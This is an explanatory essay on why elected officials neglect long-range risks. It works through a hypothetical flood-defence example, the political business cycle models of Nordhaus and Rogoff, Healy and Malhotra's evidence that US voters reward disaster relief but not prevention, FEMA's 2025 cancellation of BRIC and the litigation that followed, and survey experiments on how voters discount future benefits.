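# Electoral short-termism and long-range forecasts: why elected officials rarely act on risks beyond the next election

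## How elections change the weight a government gives to a long-range forecast

Electoral short-termism means giving less weight to a policy's effects because they come after the next election. Economists have looked for evidence of it since at least the 1940s. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, starts the history with Johan Åkerman, who in 1947 linked short swings in the American economy to the four-year presidential term. Ten years later, Anthony Downs argued that politicians seek office for the income, prestige and power that come with it. Much of the early work concerned jobs and prices. The same question arises over floods, pensions, the climate and, in recent years, artificial intelligence, where the effects of policy take longer to appear.

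In each of these fields, officials receive long-range forecasts, which concern events or trends that fall mostly after the next election. Acting on one usually takes what the political scientist Alan Jacobs calls a policy investment, a policy that imposes burdens now to produce larger benefits later. With disasters, officials choose between prevention (spending beforehand to reduce the harm) and relief (spending afterwards to help the people harmed). The incumbent takes the political damage from prevention before the next election, but much of the benefit arrives when someone else may be in office.

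An official can neglect a distant forecast without being short-sighted. There are at least five possible reasons for the neglect: ordinary time discounting, doubt about the forecast, the chance of being out of office when the benefit arrives, the lack of credit for a harm that never occurs, and the risk that a successor undoes the policy. One way to sort them is to ask which would also influence a planner who wanted the best for the population and never faced an election. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) uses such a planner, "certain of her future reappointment", as the benchmark for its model of public debt.

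### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, experts forecast a 10% chance of a flood within the next 15 years, with the same risk in every year. The flood would do $50 billion of damage, and defences costing $1 billion now would halve that.

A 10% chance of a flood over 15 years means a yearly chance p of about 0.7%, since 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.10. The defences would save $25 billion if the flood came, so their expected benefit is $2.5 billion. On these figures the government should build them. Each of the five reasons changes this calculation in a different way.

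### Discounting and doubt

Time discounting means valuing a benefit less the later it arrives. At a rate of 3% a year, the $2.5 billion shrinks to about $2.0 billion, still twice the cost. The planner would discount too, though she might argue about the rate. Ordinary discounting cannot explain a refusal to build, because the rate would have to reach about 15% a year before the defences stopped being worth their price.

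Doubt about the forecast would also affect the planner's decision. Jacobs (2004), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*, explains why doubt grows the further ahead a forecast looks. Policies whose benefits arrive slowly tend to work through long chains of cause and effect, and each link adds uncertainty. If experts are 75% confident in each step, their confidence in the final result falls from 75% for a policy that needs one step to 42% for a policy that needs three. Conditions outside the policy also change over 15 years, in ways that a minister planning for next spring can ignore. In the example, though, the defences would still roughly break even if the true chance of a flood were 5%, half the forecast.

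It is hard to say how much to doubt long-range forecasts, because few people have scored them. Many are too vague to mark right or wrong, a problem that Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes as often worse at long range. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare direct test. Groups of 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change. The forecasts were graded by Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average score worsened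 from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, and that of educated non-specialists from 0.03 to 0.08. Someone who had known in advance how often such changes would occur, and had given that rate for every country, would have scored 0.10 at 25 years. On borders, the specialists did no better than the non-specialists. Both groups' scores worsened from 0.06 to 0.15, compared with 0.17 for the known rate. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance, so these scores probably make long-range forecasting in general look more accurate than it is.

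Accuracy fell with distance, so some discount for doubt is reasonable. But it fell gradually, and election dates have no bearing on it, so a planner would have no reason to give sharply less weight to forecasts that run past year four. The true risk can also be higher than the forecast. Forecasters in the border exercise underestimated the chance of change, on average, at every range, and an official who lowered their figures further would have made the error worse.

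### The chance of being out of office

The chance of a flood within a four-year term is only about 2.8%, so the official can expect a benefit of about $0.7 billion before the next election. The programme costs $1 billion, all of it within the term. An official who counts nothing beyond the election will therefore reject a programme whose benefits to the public are worth twice its cost.

The planner would not make this calculation, because she has no date after which benefits stop counting. Ignoring every benefit that arrives after the next election also lowers an official's valuation of the defences more than the risk of losing office does. An official who gives herself even odds at every election, and counts only the benefits that arrive while she is still in office, would value the defences at about $1.1 billion after discounting, slightly more than they cost.

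Alesina and Tabellini show how the prospect of defeat can distort policy even when voters are fully rational. In their model, two parties alternate in office and want to spend public money on different things. A government that borrows today leaves its successor with higher taxes and less to spend. The spending cuts hurt the borrowing party only if it wins again, because otherwise they fall on things it doesn't value. So the less likely a government is to be re-elected, the more debt it leaves, whereas a planner certain to stay in office would leave none in the long run. Failing to prevent a flood also leaves an expense for a later government, but the comparison is loose because a flood harms supporters of both parties. An incumbent who cares about its own voters therefore has a reason to protect them from a flood that may come after it loses office.

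### Credit for a harm that never occurs

Credit is the share of a policy's benefit that voters attribute to the official who chose it. Credit for prevention is likely to be small because the benefit is harm that did not happen. In the example, about 35 of every 36 four-year terms would have no flood, with or without the defences, and voters would see only the $1 billion cost. Even if the flood came, they would see $25 billion of damage and would have to imagine the $25 billion that the defences prevented.

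If voters credit the official with 30% of the $0.7 billion benefit expected before the election, the political return is about $0.2 billion, compared with a cost of $1 billion. The 30% figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for a case like this one.

It is tempting to think that the trouble would go away if the danger were nearer. Let the same 10% chance fall within three years instead of 15. The whole expected benefit now lies inside the term, and an official who took the public's view of it would build at once. But with 30% credit the political return is still only $0.75 billion. In billions of dollars, the two cases compare as follows:

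| | 10% chance within 15 years | 10% chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, paid now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected benefit to the public | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | about 2.0 | about 2.4 |
| Expected benefit before the next election | about 0.7 | 2.5 |
| The same, with 30% credit | about 0.2 | 0.75 |

Bringing the harm forward therefore makes it possible for the official to break even, but only with enough credit for the benefit. In the three-year case, the official needs credit for 40% of it. In the 15-year case, even full credit would not be enough, because only $0.7 billion of the benefit falls before the election.

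Two formal models give reasons to expect that politicians will get little credit for prevention. In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden study a policymaker whose employer sees neither his ability nor his effort and has to judge both from results. If a crisis is rare enough, he neglects prevention and works on other things, even when the crisis would be a catastrophe and the employer would want him to guard against it. Because such a crisis seldom happens, it is a poor test of who prepared for it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who cannot observe what motivates a politician. These voters know for certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than is good for voters, but still re-elect them at very high rates. If this is right, better-informed voters would not necessarily solve the problem.

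Evidence on voters is mixed. American voters have rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness. However, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2025) finds that people, when asked directly, strongly support prevention and candidates who pursue it. Both findings can hold if voters want prevention but cannot tell who provided it.

None of this would matter to the planner. She would count the $25 billion saved whether or not anyone thanked her for it.

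### The risk that a successor undoes the policy

A policy investment has to survive at least one election before it produces benefits. Jacobs, using the political scientist Terry Moe's term, calls the risk that it won't "political uncertainty". A later government may reverse any policy, but most have done some good by then, whereas a long-term investment may have produced only costs. Some investments also give later governments a motive to end them. A pension fund built up through years of higher contributions is a convenient source of money for the next government's own plans. Roads and bridges are safer because they are hard to turn back into cash.

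The flood defences lie between the two. Suppose they need yearly upkeep, and the next government may stop paying for it at the start of year five, after which they protect nobody. By then they would have produced about $0.64 billion of discounted benefit, leaving about $1.35 billion at risk. The defences are still worth building if the chance that the government stops paying is below about 74%.

If the planner held office forever, she could ignore the risk of a successor reversing her policy. If she expected to hand over power one day, she would have to consider that risk, however little she cared about votes, because reversal destroys the benefit itself and not just her share of it. A conscientious official in a democracy has the same problem. She may reject a good policy because she expects the other side to undo it, and from outside this will look exactly like short-termism. The usual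 remedy is a commitment device, which is a law, fund or independent body that makes it harder for a later government to abandon a policy.

### Incumbents who favour what voters can see

The best-known formal account of electoral incentives is the political business cycle, which the economist William Nordhaus set out in 1975. Looking back on the theory, Nordhaus (1989) traced it to obvious facts of life: voters care about the economy and politicians care about power. In the simplified version that Dubois gives, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting inflation rise above what people expect, and people expect whatever inflation they saw in the previous period. Voters dislike both inflation and unemployment. There are two periods, with an election at the end of the second, and the government wants to make the following sum as large as possible:

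V = V₁ / (1 + ρ) + V₂

V₁ and V₂ measure how well voters think of the government's record in each period, and ρ is the rate at which they forget. Time discounting gives less weight to later periods, whereas ρ gives less weight to earlier ones, because voters have partly forgotten them by polling day. So after an election the government holds inflation below expectations and accepts higher unemployment, then lets inflation rise before the next election to gain jobs. It leaves the resulting high inflation to be dealt with after the vote. Nordhaus concluded, in a line that Jacobs quotes, that a democracy that judges its parties on past results "will make decisions biased against future generations".

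Voters who care as much about the distant future as about next year can still vote against a government that invests in it. Jacobs points out that people may judge a government on its record because the record is the easiest guide they have to what it will do next. A policy investment looks bad on that test because, at election time, it has lowered living standards a little and has not yet raised them. A voter who expects current conditions to continue will prefer the candidate who never invested.

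Statistical tests of the 1975 model gave mixed results, and critics soon objected to its treatment of voters. They argued that if people can foresee what the government will do, it cannot surprise them with inflation, and the cycle disappears. Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, rebuilt the theory without gullible voters. In his model, people reason well but learn only after a delay how competent their government is, meaning how well it can provide public services without waste. An incumbent can look competent before the vote by spending more on things people notice at once and less on investment, which they notice only later. The cycle therefore appears in the public budget rather than in inflation and jobs. This model is more relevant to long-range forecasts than the 1975 one because flood defences are the kind of spending that such an incumbent would postpone.

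Governments do pay for policies that take more than one term to produce benefits, so these incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Jacobs compares public debt in Europe between the 1960s and the 1990s. Belgium's debt rose from 50% to 120% of national product, while the United Kingdom's fell from about 75% to below 30%. Economic luck explains part of the gap, but much of it reflects choices about taxes and spending by politicians who all faced elections.

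### Jacobs's three hurdles

To explain this variation, Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, sets out three conditions that a policy investment must meet and tests the argument on the history of pensions in four countries. These conditions do not correspond one to one with the five reasons, and they involve a group of people whom the worked example left out.

Electoral risk is the hurdle closest to the models above. Jacobs traces it to voters' limited attention. People notice a new tax more readily than a reduced danger, so an official can expect blame for the cost and little credit for the benefit. The risk is lower when a governing party's opponents are divided, as they were in Britain in the 1980s. The party then has what Jacobs calls electoral slack, meaning it can lose some votes and stay in power. Officials can also reduce the risk by making the cost harder to see, either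 by starting it just after an election or by freezing a yearly increase instead of cutting a benefit. Or they can share the blame by bringing the opposition into the agreement. In the worked example, an official with 30% credit would have to keep voters from noticing about four-fifths of the $1 billion to break even over a four-year term.

The second hurdle is prediction, which is difficult because long-term effects are complex. This largely overlaps with doubt about the forecast, but Jacobs focuses on how people form beliefs when nobody can calculate the odds properly. Voters and ministers have limited attention and use mental shortcuts to judge what causes what. Two governments with the same report may therefore reach different conclusions about whether the investment will be worthwhile, regardless of when they next face the voters.

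The third, institutional capacity, concerns organised interests. The groups that might have to pay the $1 billion, such as landowners, builders and ratepayers in the towns upstream, can press the government to make somebody else pay. Jacobs argues that interest groups generally prefer gaining at another group's expense to a bargain in which they give something up today for a larger return later. A government whose institutions cannot hold them to such a bargain may fail to invest even if its voters are patient and its forecasters are right.

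Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand scholar of public policy, restates the three in positive form, as electoral safety, expected long-term social returns and institutional capacity. Jacobs warns that politicians will not necessarily look after the future just because they are safe from voters. A minister with a secure majority still has a limited budget and many possible investments, and will pay for flood defences only if she believes they will do more good than the schools or railways she could build with the same money.

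## Disaster spending in the United States: votes for relief, none for prevention

The US federal government records what it spends on disaster prevention and relief in each county, which allows an unusually direct test of whether voters give credit for prevention. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year to property and crops. Federal spending averaged $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention, or about $16 on relief for every dollar on prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compiled these figures, all in 2008 prices, and asked whether election results could help explain the imbalance.

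The gap between relief and prevention spending grew over the period. In the three years before the 1988 election, Washington spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on prevention. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on prevention. The $0.53 excludes grants to fire departments that followed the September 11 attacks and were mostly meant to address terrorism. Including them raises prevention spending to $3.55, still about 5 cents for every dollar of relief. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that one reason for the shift was that critics had focused on the government's failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

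### Comparing each county with itself

Healy and Malhotra tried to explain the share of the vote that went to the president's party in about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They chose presidential elections because the executive branch has a lot of control over disaster spending.

Their spending data came from a Census Bureau record that gives the county and programme for each federal payment. They used official programme descriptions to classify spending as relief or prevention. Relief included compensation for farmers' lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Prevention included flood control by the Army Corps of Engineers, beach protection, firefighter training and hurricane planning. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before each election. They took figures for disaster damage from a separate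 database.

A simple comparison between counties would mislead. A county on the Gulf coast receives more relief than one in Vermont, and it also votes differently for reasons that have nothing to do with hurricanes. Healy and Malhotra dealt with this by estimating an equation with fixed effects:

Vote = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × prevention + b₄ × previous vote + error

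The county effect is a constant for each county that accounts for anything that stays the same there over the whole period, such as a long-standing party loyalty or a position on a flood plain. The year effect is a constant for each election that accounts for anything that shifted the vote nationwide, such as a recession or an unpopular president. If the president's party does three points better than usual in a county, in a year when it does two points better everywhere, the model uses local spending, damage and the previous vote to explain only the remaining point.

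The equation uses the logarithm of one plus spending per person in dollars, so that the few counties that received enormous sums don't dominate the result. The logarithm also gives a rise from $1 to $10 per person far more weight than a rise from $101 to $110.

Fixed effects do not control for local conditions that change from one election to the next. Healy and Malhotra added controls for income, race and other federal spending, and the results barely changed. A harder problem is that relief is partly political. They found that a county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Their equation controls for that vote, but it will overestimate the votes that relief wins if administrations also favour counties where their support is already rising.

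### The effect on votes

The main estimate for relief, b₂, was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. The estimate for prevention was −0.136, with a standard error of 0.104, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates are easier to interpret as the effect of raising spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

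| Type of spending | Change in the vote for the president's party, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.8 | +0.3 to +1.2 |
| Relief paid directly to individuals | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Relief for whole communities | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| All prevention | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| Prevention projects begun and finished within one term | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| Prevention paid directly to individuals | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.5 |
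| Prevention for whole communities | −0.2 | −0.5 to +0.1 |

Healy and Malhotra estimate that relief spending won votes at a cost of about $27,000 each, but no kind of prevention spending won a measurable number. The largest effect of prevention consistent with the data, about a tenth of a point, is smaller than the smallest for relief. That figure is for spending of ten dollars per person, far more than the government normally spent on prevention, so any reward at ordinary levels would have been even smaller.

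The federal money did not significantly increase votes for governors either. In a preliminary test on Senate elections, the estimated effect of prevention spending was also near zero, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s, is the closest thing to an exception. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote shifted 1.9 points more in the party's favour in the recipients' counties than elsewhere, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006). But FEMA had selected the communities, and Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other differences between them and the rest of the country, so they call the result only suggestive.

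### What a dollar of prevention was worth

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage prevention averted, since voters would be right to ignore it if it did little good. They compared the damage in each county during one election cycle with the prevention money it had received in the previous two cycles, again using county and year effects. They also controlled for earlier damage, because prevention money tends to go to places recently hit by disasters, and those places tend to have less damage in the next cycle with or without the money. With that control, a 1% rise in prevention spending reduced later damage by about 0.105%.

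The value of a dollar follows in three steps:

- Prevention spending over two cycles averaged $670 million (each cycle here means the three years before an election), so a 1% rise cost $6.7 million.
- Damage in one cycle averaged $47.0 billion, and 0.105% of that is about $49.4 million.
- Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of damage averted for each extra dollar.

The $7.37 is the saving in a single cycle. Levees and reinforced buildings keep working after that, though they wear out. Healy and Malhotra assumed annual interest of 4% and annual wear of 6%, which together make each cycle's saving worth about two-thirds of the one before. At the time of spending, the first $7.37 is worth about $5.00, the next cycle's saving about $3.40, the one after that about $2.30, and so on. The total is about $15.

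The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle saving per dollar spent, based on the standard error on the 0.105%. Even the low end exceeds the cost, and the figures exclude any lives saved.

Healy and Malhotra also warn that $7.37 is an average over the projects the government chose to pay for. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would have saved less. They calculate that adding $1 per person to prevention around the year 2000, about $291 million, would have left the country about $4.07 billion better off. That figure holds only if the extra projects would have worked as well as the existing ones. But even at a return of $3 per dollar, the gain would have been nearly $600 million.

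Much of the benefit of prevention spending arrived within one or two election cycles, which is soon compared with pensions or climate policy. A long delay therefore cannot be the main reason for neglecting prevention that pays for itself so quickly. Even so, the measured savings all came after the next election, and voters would not have rewarded an incumbent for them.

### Why prevention earns so little credit

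The best-supported explanation Healy and Malhotra consider is that people reward money paid to them personally. Relief often arrives as a payment to a farmer or a family, whereas a levee protects a whole town, including people who vote for the other side. When Healy and Malhotra separated direct payments from relief for shared needs such as debris removal, only the direct payments won votes. The relief for shared needs did no better than prevention. The same test could not work for prevention because only 0.4% of that spending went to individuals, which is why the range for that row of the table is so wide.

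Voters may also fail to reward prevention because they don't notice it. Journalists cover rescues and emergency aid, but a wider drainage channel gets little attention. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters responded to prevention projects above a certain size and found no sign that they did. However, size is a poor measure of visibility, since a costly project may be underground, and they had no data on news coverage.

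Voters may also credit a project too late, after the president who funded it has left office. To test this, Healy and Malhotra looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45% of prevention spending. These won no more votes than the rest. The researchers conclude that late credit is probably not the main reason voters don't reward prevention. But their test doesn't account for projects that are finished within a term and prove useful only after it, such as a flood wall completed in year three when the river stays low until year six.

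They also checked whether the president's party did better in damaged counties that had received more prevention money in the previous cycle, since the benefits of prevention are easier to see after a disaster. They found no effect. But this is not a clean test of gratitude, because in two of the four elections it covers, 1996 and 2004, the White House had changed hands since the money was spent. Voters who wanted to thank the party responsible would have had to vote against the incumbent.

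The last explanation is that voters cannot see the damage that prevention spending averted, whereas a family that receives a relief payment knows exactly how much it gained. Healy and Malhotra did not test this explanation, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it with election returns. Project Impact illustrates the problem. Some observers credited it with limiting the damage from the Nisqually earthquake, which struck the Seattle area in February 2001. By then the administration that created the programme had left office, and its successor cancelled it on the day of the earthquake.

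Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic" for rewarding relief after a disaster but not prevention before it. Contrary to the theory of political business cycles, voters in their data did not favour spending just before an election over spending a year or two earlier. An incumbent would therefore have gained no votes by moving prevention spending into an election year.

### How rational voters can punish prevention

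Voters could behave this way without being ignorant or impatient. In Gailmard and Patty's model, rational voters who cannot see politicians' motives re-elect incumbents who neglect prevention and would punish one who spent more on it. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior.

An example with invented numbers shows how hidden motives can lead officials to spend too little on prevention. Suppose 80 of every 100 politicians want to serve the public, and the other 20 want to steer contracts to friends in construction. Voters know these proportions but cannot tell which politicians are which. Each official can spend $200 million on flood defences, which is too little, or $1 billion, which is the right amount.

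The larger programme is more tempting to an official with friends to reward. Voters expect 12 of the 20 dishonest officials to risk it, but only 8 of the 80 honest ones. An official who spends $1 billion therefore has a 60% chance of being dishonest, compared with 20% for an untried challenger. Even a voter who wants the defences will prefer the challenger, because the money is already committed by election day and the vote decides only who will control the next budget.

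Honest officials foresee this and spend $200 million. Dishonest ones do the same if they value staying in office more than one round of contracts. Because everybody spends the same amount, voters cannot infer motives from spending, and the incumbent is as likely to be honest as the challenger. Any small advantage, such as experience, is enough to get her re-elected. Voters know she has spent too little, but they also know that her replacement would do the same.

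Voters would be better off if they could promise in advance to re-elect anyone who built proper disaster defences, but they would have good reason to break that promise once construction had begun.

Gailmard and Patty's explanation leads to different remedies from Healy and Malhotra's. If voters fail to notice prevention, publicity should help. If they notice it but suspect the motives behind it, publicity could make matters worse, and having independent experts choose the projects would be more useful. We can't tell from the election data which explanation is right. The estimated effect of prevention spending is slightly negative, as we would expect if voters were suspicious, but it is also consistent with zero. And if nearly all incumbents avoid spending more on prevention, there will be few cases in which voters could punish them for it. However, the suspicion explanation requires voters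 to know roughly what the government spends on prevention, which seems unlikely when the sum was $1.59 per person over the three years before the 2000 election.

### What election returns leave open

A vote for president combines a judgement on disaster policy with judgements on the economy, war and the candidates, so a voter who cares about flood defences may have no way of showing it, especially if both candidates neglect them. Healy and Malhotra's results establish that presidents gained no measurable votes from prevention, but leave open whether people wanted it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, uses survey evidence to dispute the view that they did not. Election returns also do not show what politicians believe voters will reward, and those beliefs may be wrong.

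Healy and Malhotra describe a case in which voters did support prevention. In November 2006, Californians approved Proposition 1E, a ballot measure that let the state borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, including $3 billion for levees in the Central Valley. It won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which had little to gain directly from most of the work. Because people were voting on prevention itself, they did not have to work out which politician deserved the credit or whether that politician could be trusted.

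The timing of the vote suggests that this support has limits. Experts had called the valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Public attention then faded, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and flood walls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as the top concern. The two questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller.

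Long projects can fall behind schedule once attention fades. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government set out to improve the levees around New Orleans and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

### BRIC, and its cancellation in 2025

Federal spending on prevention grew after the years that Healy and Malhotra studied. In 2018, Congress passed a law that lets the president set aside money for prevention with each major disaster declaration. The amount equals 6% of the estimated cost of several kinds of federal disaster aid, according to the Congressional Research Service. This ties prevention funding to relief spending, which is already popular. The disaster declarations for COVID-19 soon made the prevention fund very large.

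In 2020, FEMA used this money to start Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a grant competition for states, tribes and local governments. A 2021 infrastructure law added $1 billion over five years. In the first four annual rounds, FEMA offered about $4.8 billion, received requests for $15.7 billion and selected 1,940 applications worth $4.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). State and local officials evidently wanted prevention projects when the federal government paid for most of them.

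Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) cites figures from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, showing that FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award a grant. By March 2025, about five years after the programme began, FEMA had paid out $62 million in reimbursements and closed 37 grants, so a full presidential term had passed with very little finished work to show.

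On April 4, 2025, less than three months into Trump's second term, FEMA announced that it was ending its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) program. It said that about $882 million from the infrastructure law would go back to the Treasury or to Congress for other uses. Twelve days later, it said that fully funded projects could continue if construction had started but would end if it had not. The rule ended projects that had produced only costs, which are the most vulnerable when control of the government changes.

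Highlands, a flood-prone New Jersey borough of about 5,000 people, was one of the places affected. It had planned to spend about $16 million on new storm drains, pumps, wetlands and a basin under a sports field to hold back rainwater. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that the borough learned in 2024 that it would receive a $12 million BRIC grant, nearly as much as its annual budget. The cancellation came before any of the money arrived. Highlands then began looking for ways to pay for each part of the plan separately, with little hope of completing all of it.

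The administration called BRIC "wasteful and ineffective". In its *Update on BRIC Program* (2026), FEMA blamed the Biden administration for bureaucracy, inefficiency and a focus on climate change. The long reviews lend some support to the complaint about bureaucracy, but shutting the programme down did not speed them up. There is no direct evidence that electoral calculation motivated the shutdown. Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest only that a president would have had little reason to expect voters to punish it.

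### The response of the courts, Congress and FEMA

Twenty states sued in July 2025. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended BRIC, "contrary to publicity otherwise". In August the judge barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else, and on December 11 ruled that the government had ended the programme unlawfully. FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable. The states went back to court in February 2026, and on March 6 the judge gave FEMA 21 days to invite new applications.

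The lawsuit suggests that prevention is easier to defend once officials have a specific sum to lose. Few residents of Highlands could have estimated how much flood damage the new drains would prevent, but their mayor had a definite figure to cite, the $12 million that the borough had lost. According to Bureaucracy Times, Maryland's attorney general likewise publicised more than $80 million in grants at risk in his state.

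The ruling protected the programme's existence but did not order FEMA to award any particular grant, and it left the agency free to replace BRIC with a different prevention programme. FEMA awarded no BRIC grants between April 2025 and March 2026. The 2018 law has another weakness as a commitment device, because it permits the 6% set-aside but does not require it. FEMA's monthly reports to April 2026 recorded no new money set aside for BRIC after March 2025, although about $5.1 billion remained available.

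FEMA reopened the competition on March 25, 2026, two days before the court's deadline, with $1 billion for two fiscal years. Applications closed on July 23, and FEMA (2026) limited each applicant to 15% of the total. FEMA (2026) also said that it would no longer pay for projects in phases, use a national panel to score applications, or fund planning and technical advice. It presented these changes as a way to move money faster and give states more responsibility. They may achieve that, but small places without engineers will find it harder to apply. Dropping the panel also removes an outside check that could have reassured voters who suspect favouritism.

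Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government watchdog dings FEMA for staff reductions and lack of planning* reports that a House committee approved a bill to reform FEMA in September 2025. The version posted on Bill Sponsor would simplify applications for prevention grants and order a study of the benefits of prevention. The study would at least give voters and officials an estimate of the damage that prevention avoids.

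Members of Congress also kept funding prevention through earmarks, which direct money to projects they name, usually in their own state or district. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* found that, apart from earmarks, FEMA had approved no new money under its main prevention programmes since March 2025, although it continued to fund some projects from earlier years. Unlike a national competition, an earmark gives a member a project that she can claim as her own before a flood happens.

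By late 2026, FEMA had begun to commit larger sums again. In late October, shortly before the midterm elections, it offered $400 million to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million in grants for recovery and prevention (Lawrence, 2026, *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*).

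## Surveys that ask voters about prevention and distant benefits

Surveys can help show whether voters want prevention even though they don't reward it at the polls, because researchers can tell respondents what a policy costs, when its benefits arrive and who chose it. Researchers can also vary one of those facts at random and see whether opinions change.

### A pension reform with benefits in five, ten or 40 years

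Many writers on politics assume that people value a policy less when its benefits come later. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, ran what they describe as the first direct test. In two online surveys in 2008, they told people that Social Security, the American public pension programme that workers fund through a payroll tax, would one day run short of money, forcing large tax increases and benefit cuts. A smaller tax increase and benefit cut now, they said, would build up savings and avoid the larger ones. They randomly assigned respondents to read that the shortage would begin in five, ten or 40 years, so they could attribute differences between the groups in average support for acting now to timing.

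In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) reported the first survey, of 1,067 people, about 59% of whom opposed the reform. Support averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was 0.10 higher when the benefits were five years away than when they were 40 years away. They found a gap of about the same size between people with and without a college degree. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, a later account of the whole study, Jacobs and Matthews (2013) reported that support was nearly 20 percent higher for the five-year version than for the 40-year version.

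A planner who never faces an election would also prefer the earlier benefit. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 40 years away is worth about 36% as much as the same benefit five years away. Lower support for the later benefit therefore doesn't show that voters are unusually short-sighted, and Jacobs and Matthews wrote that the pattern "does not suggest radical discounting".

In some versions, the return on the sacrifice fell from about 15% a year with a five-year wait to about 2% with a 40-year wait. In others, the benefits grew with the delay to keep the return constant. Support fell with delay by about as much in both, so respondents also were not weighing the reform as an investor would.

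The experiment may understate how much people discount. When the researchers asked afterwards how soon the trouble would begin, the median answer was 20 years in the group told 40 years and six in the group told five. Many people seem not to have believed the longer forecast, so the groups' median expectations differed by 14 years rather than 35.

### Impatience or doubt

People might prefer early benefits because they are impatient, or because they doubt that late ones will ever arrive.

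Jacobs and Matthews measured trust in government by asking whether people in government waste taxpayers' money. In the first survey, among people who said government wastes a lot, willingness to pay for the reform fell by 18 points on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away instead of five. Among people with more trust, the delay had no detectable effect.

This result calls for caution because it comes from respondents who had read nothing about the reform's chances of success, and because the researchers reached it by narrowing their analysis in several steps. Answers to two other questions about trust, on whether politicians are crooked and whether government serves special interests, made no difference. Jacobs and Matthews argue that the relevant kind of distrust, when a government proposes to save money for decades, is the belief that it wastes money. That is plausible,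 but people who trust the government with money may also differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

A second test avoided this problem by randomly assigning some respondents to read that experts agreed the plan would work and that it was "a simple matter of bookkeeping". This reassurance did not clearly change the effect of delay in the first survey, but Jacobs and Matthews report that it made the effect significantly smaller in the full study. They found little sign of impatience, and in their 2012 article they attribute much of the discounting to uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would keep to it.

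If voters expect a later government to raid the pension savings, just as officials may expect a successor to undo their policies, a commitment device should win votes as well as protect the investment. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the law reserved the money for that purpose in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government would oversee the project than when Congress would. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) develops this idea into a general theory in which support for public investment depends on how credible institutions make the promised benefits.

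### Delay compared with taxes and other features

Later experiments elsewhere also found a preference for early benefits. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, cites one in Japan, where support fell roughly in a straight line as the delay grew to 50 years. The paper also cites a Finnish experiment by Christensen and Rapeli, which is especially useful because it compares the effect of delay with those of taxes, expert opinion and other policy features.

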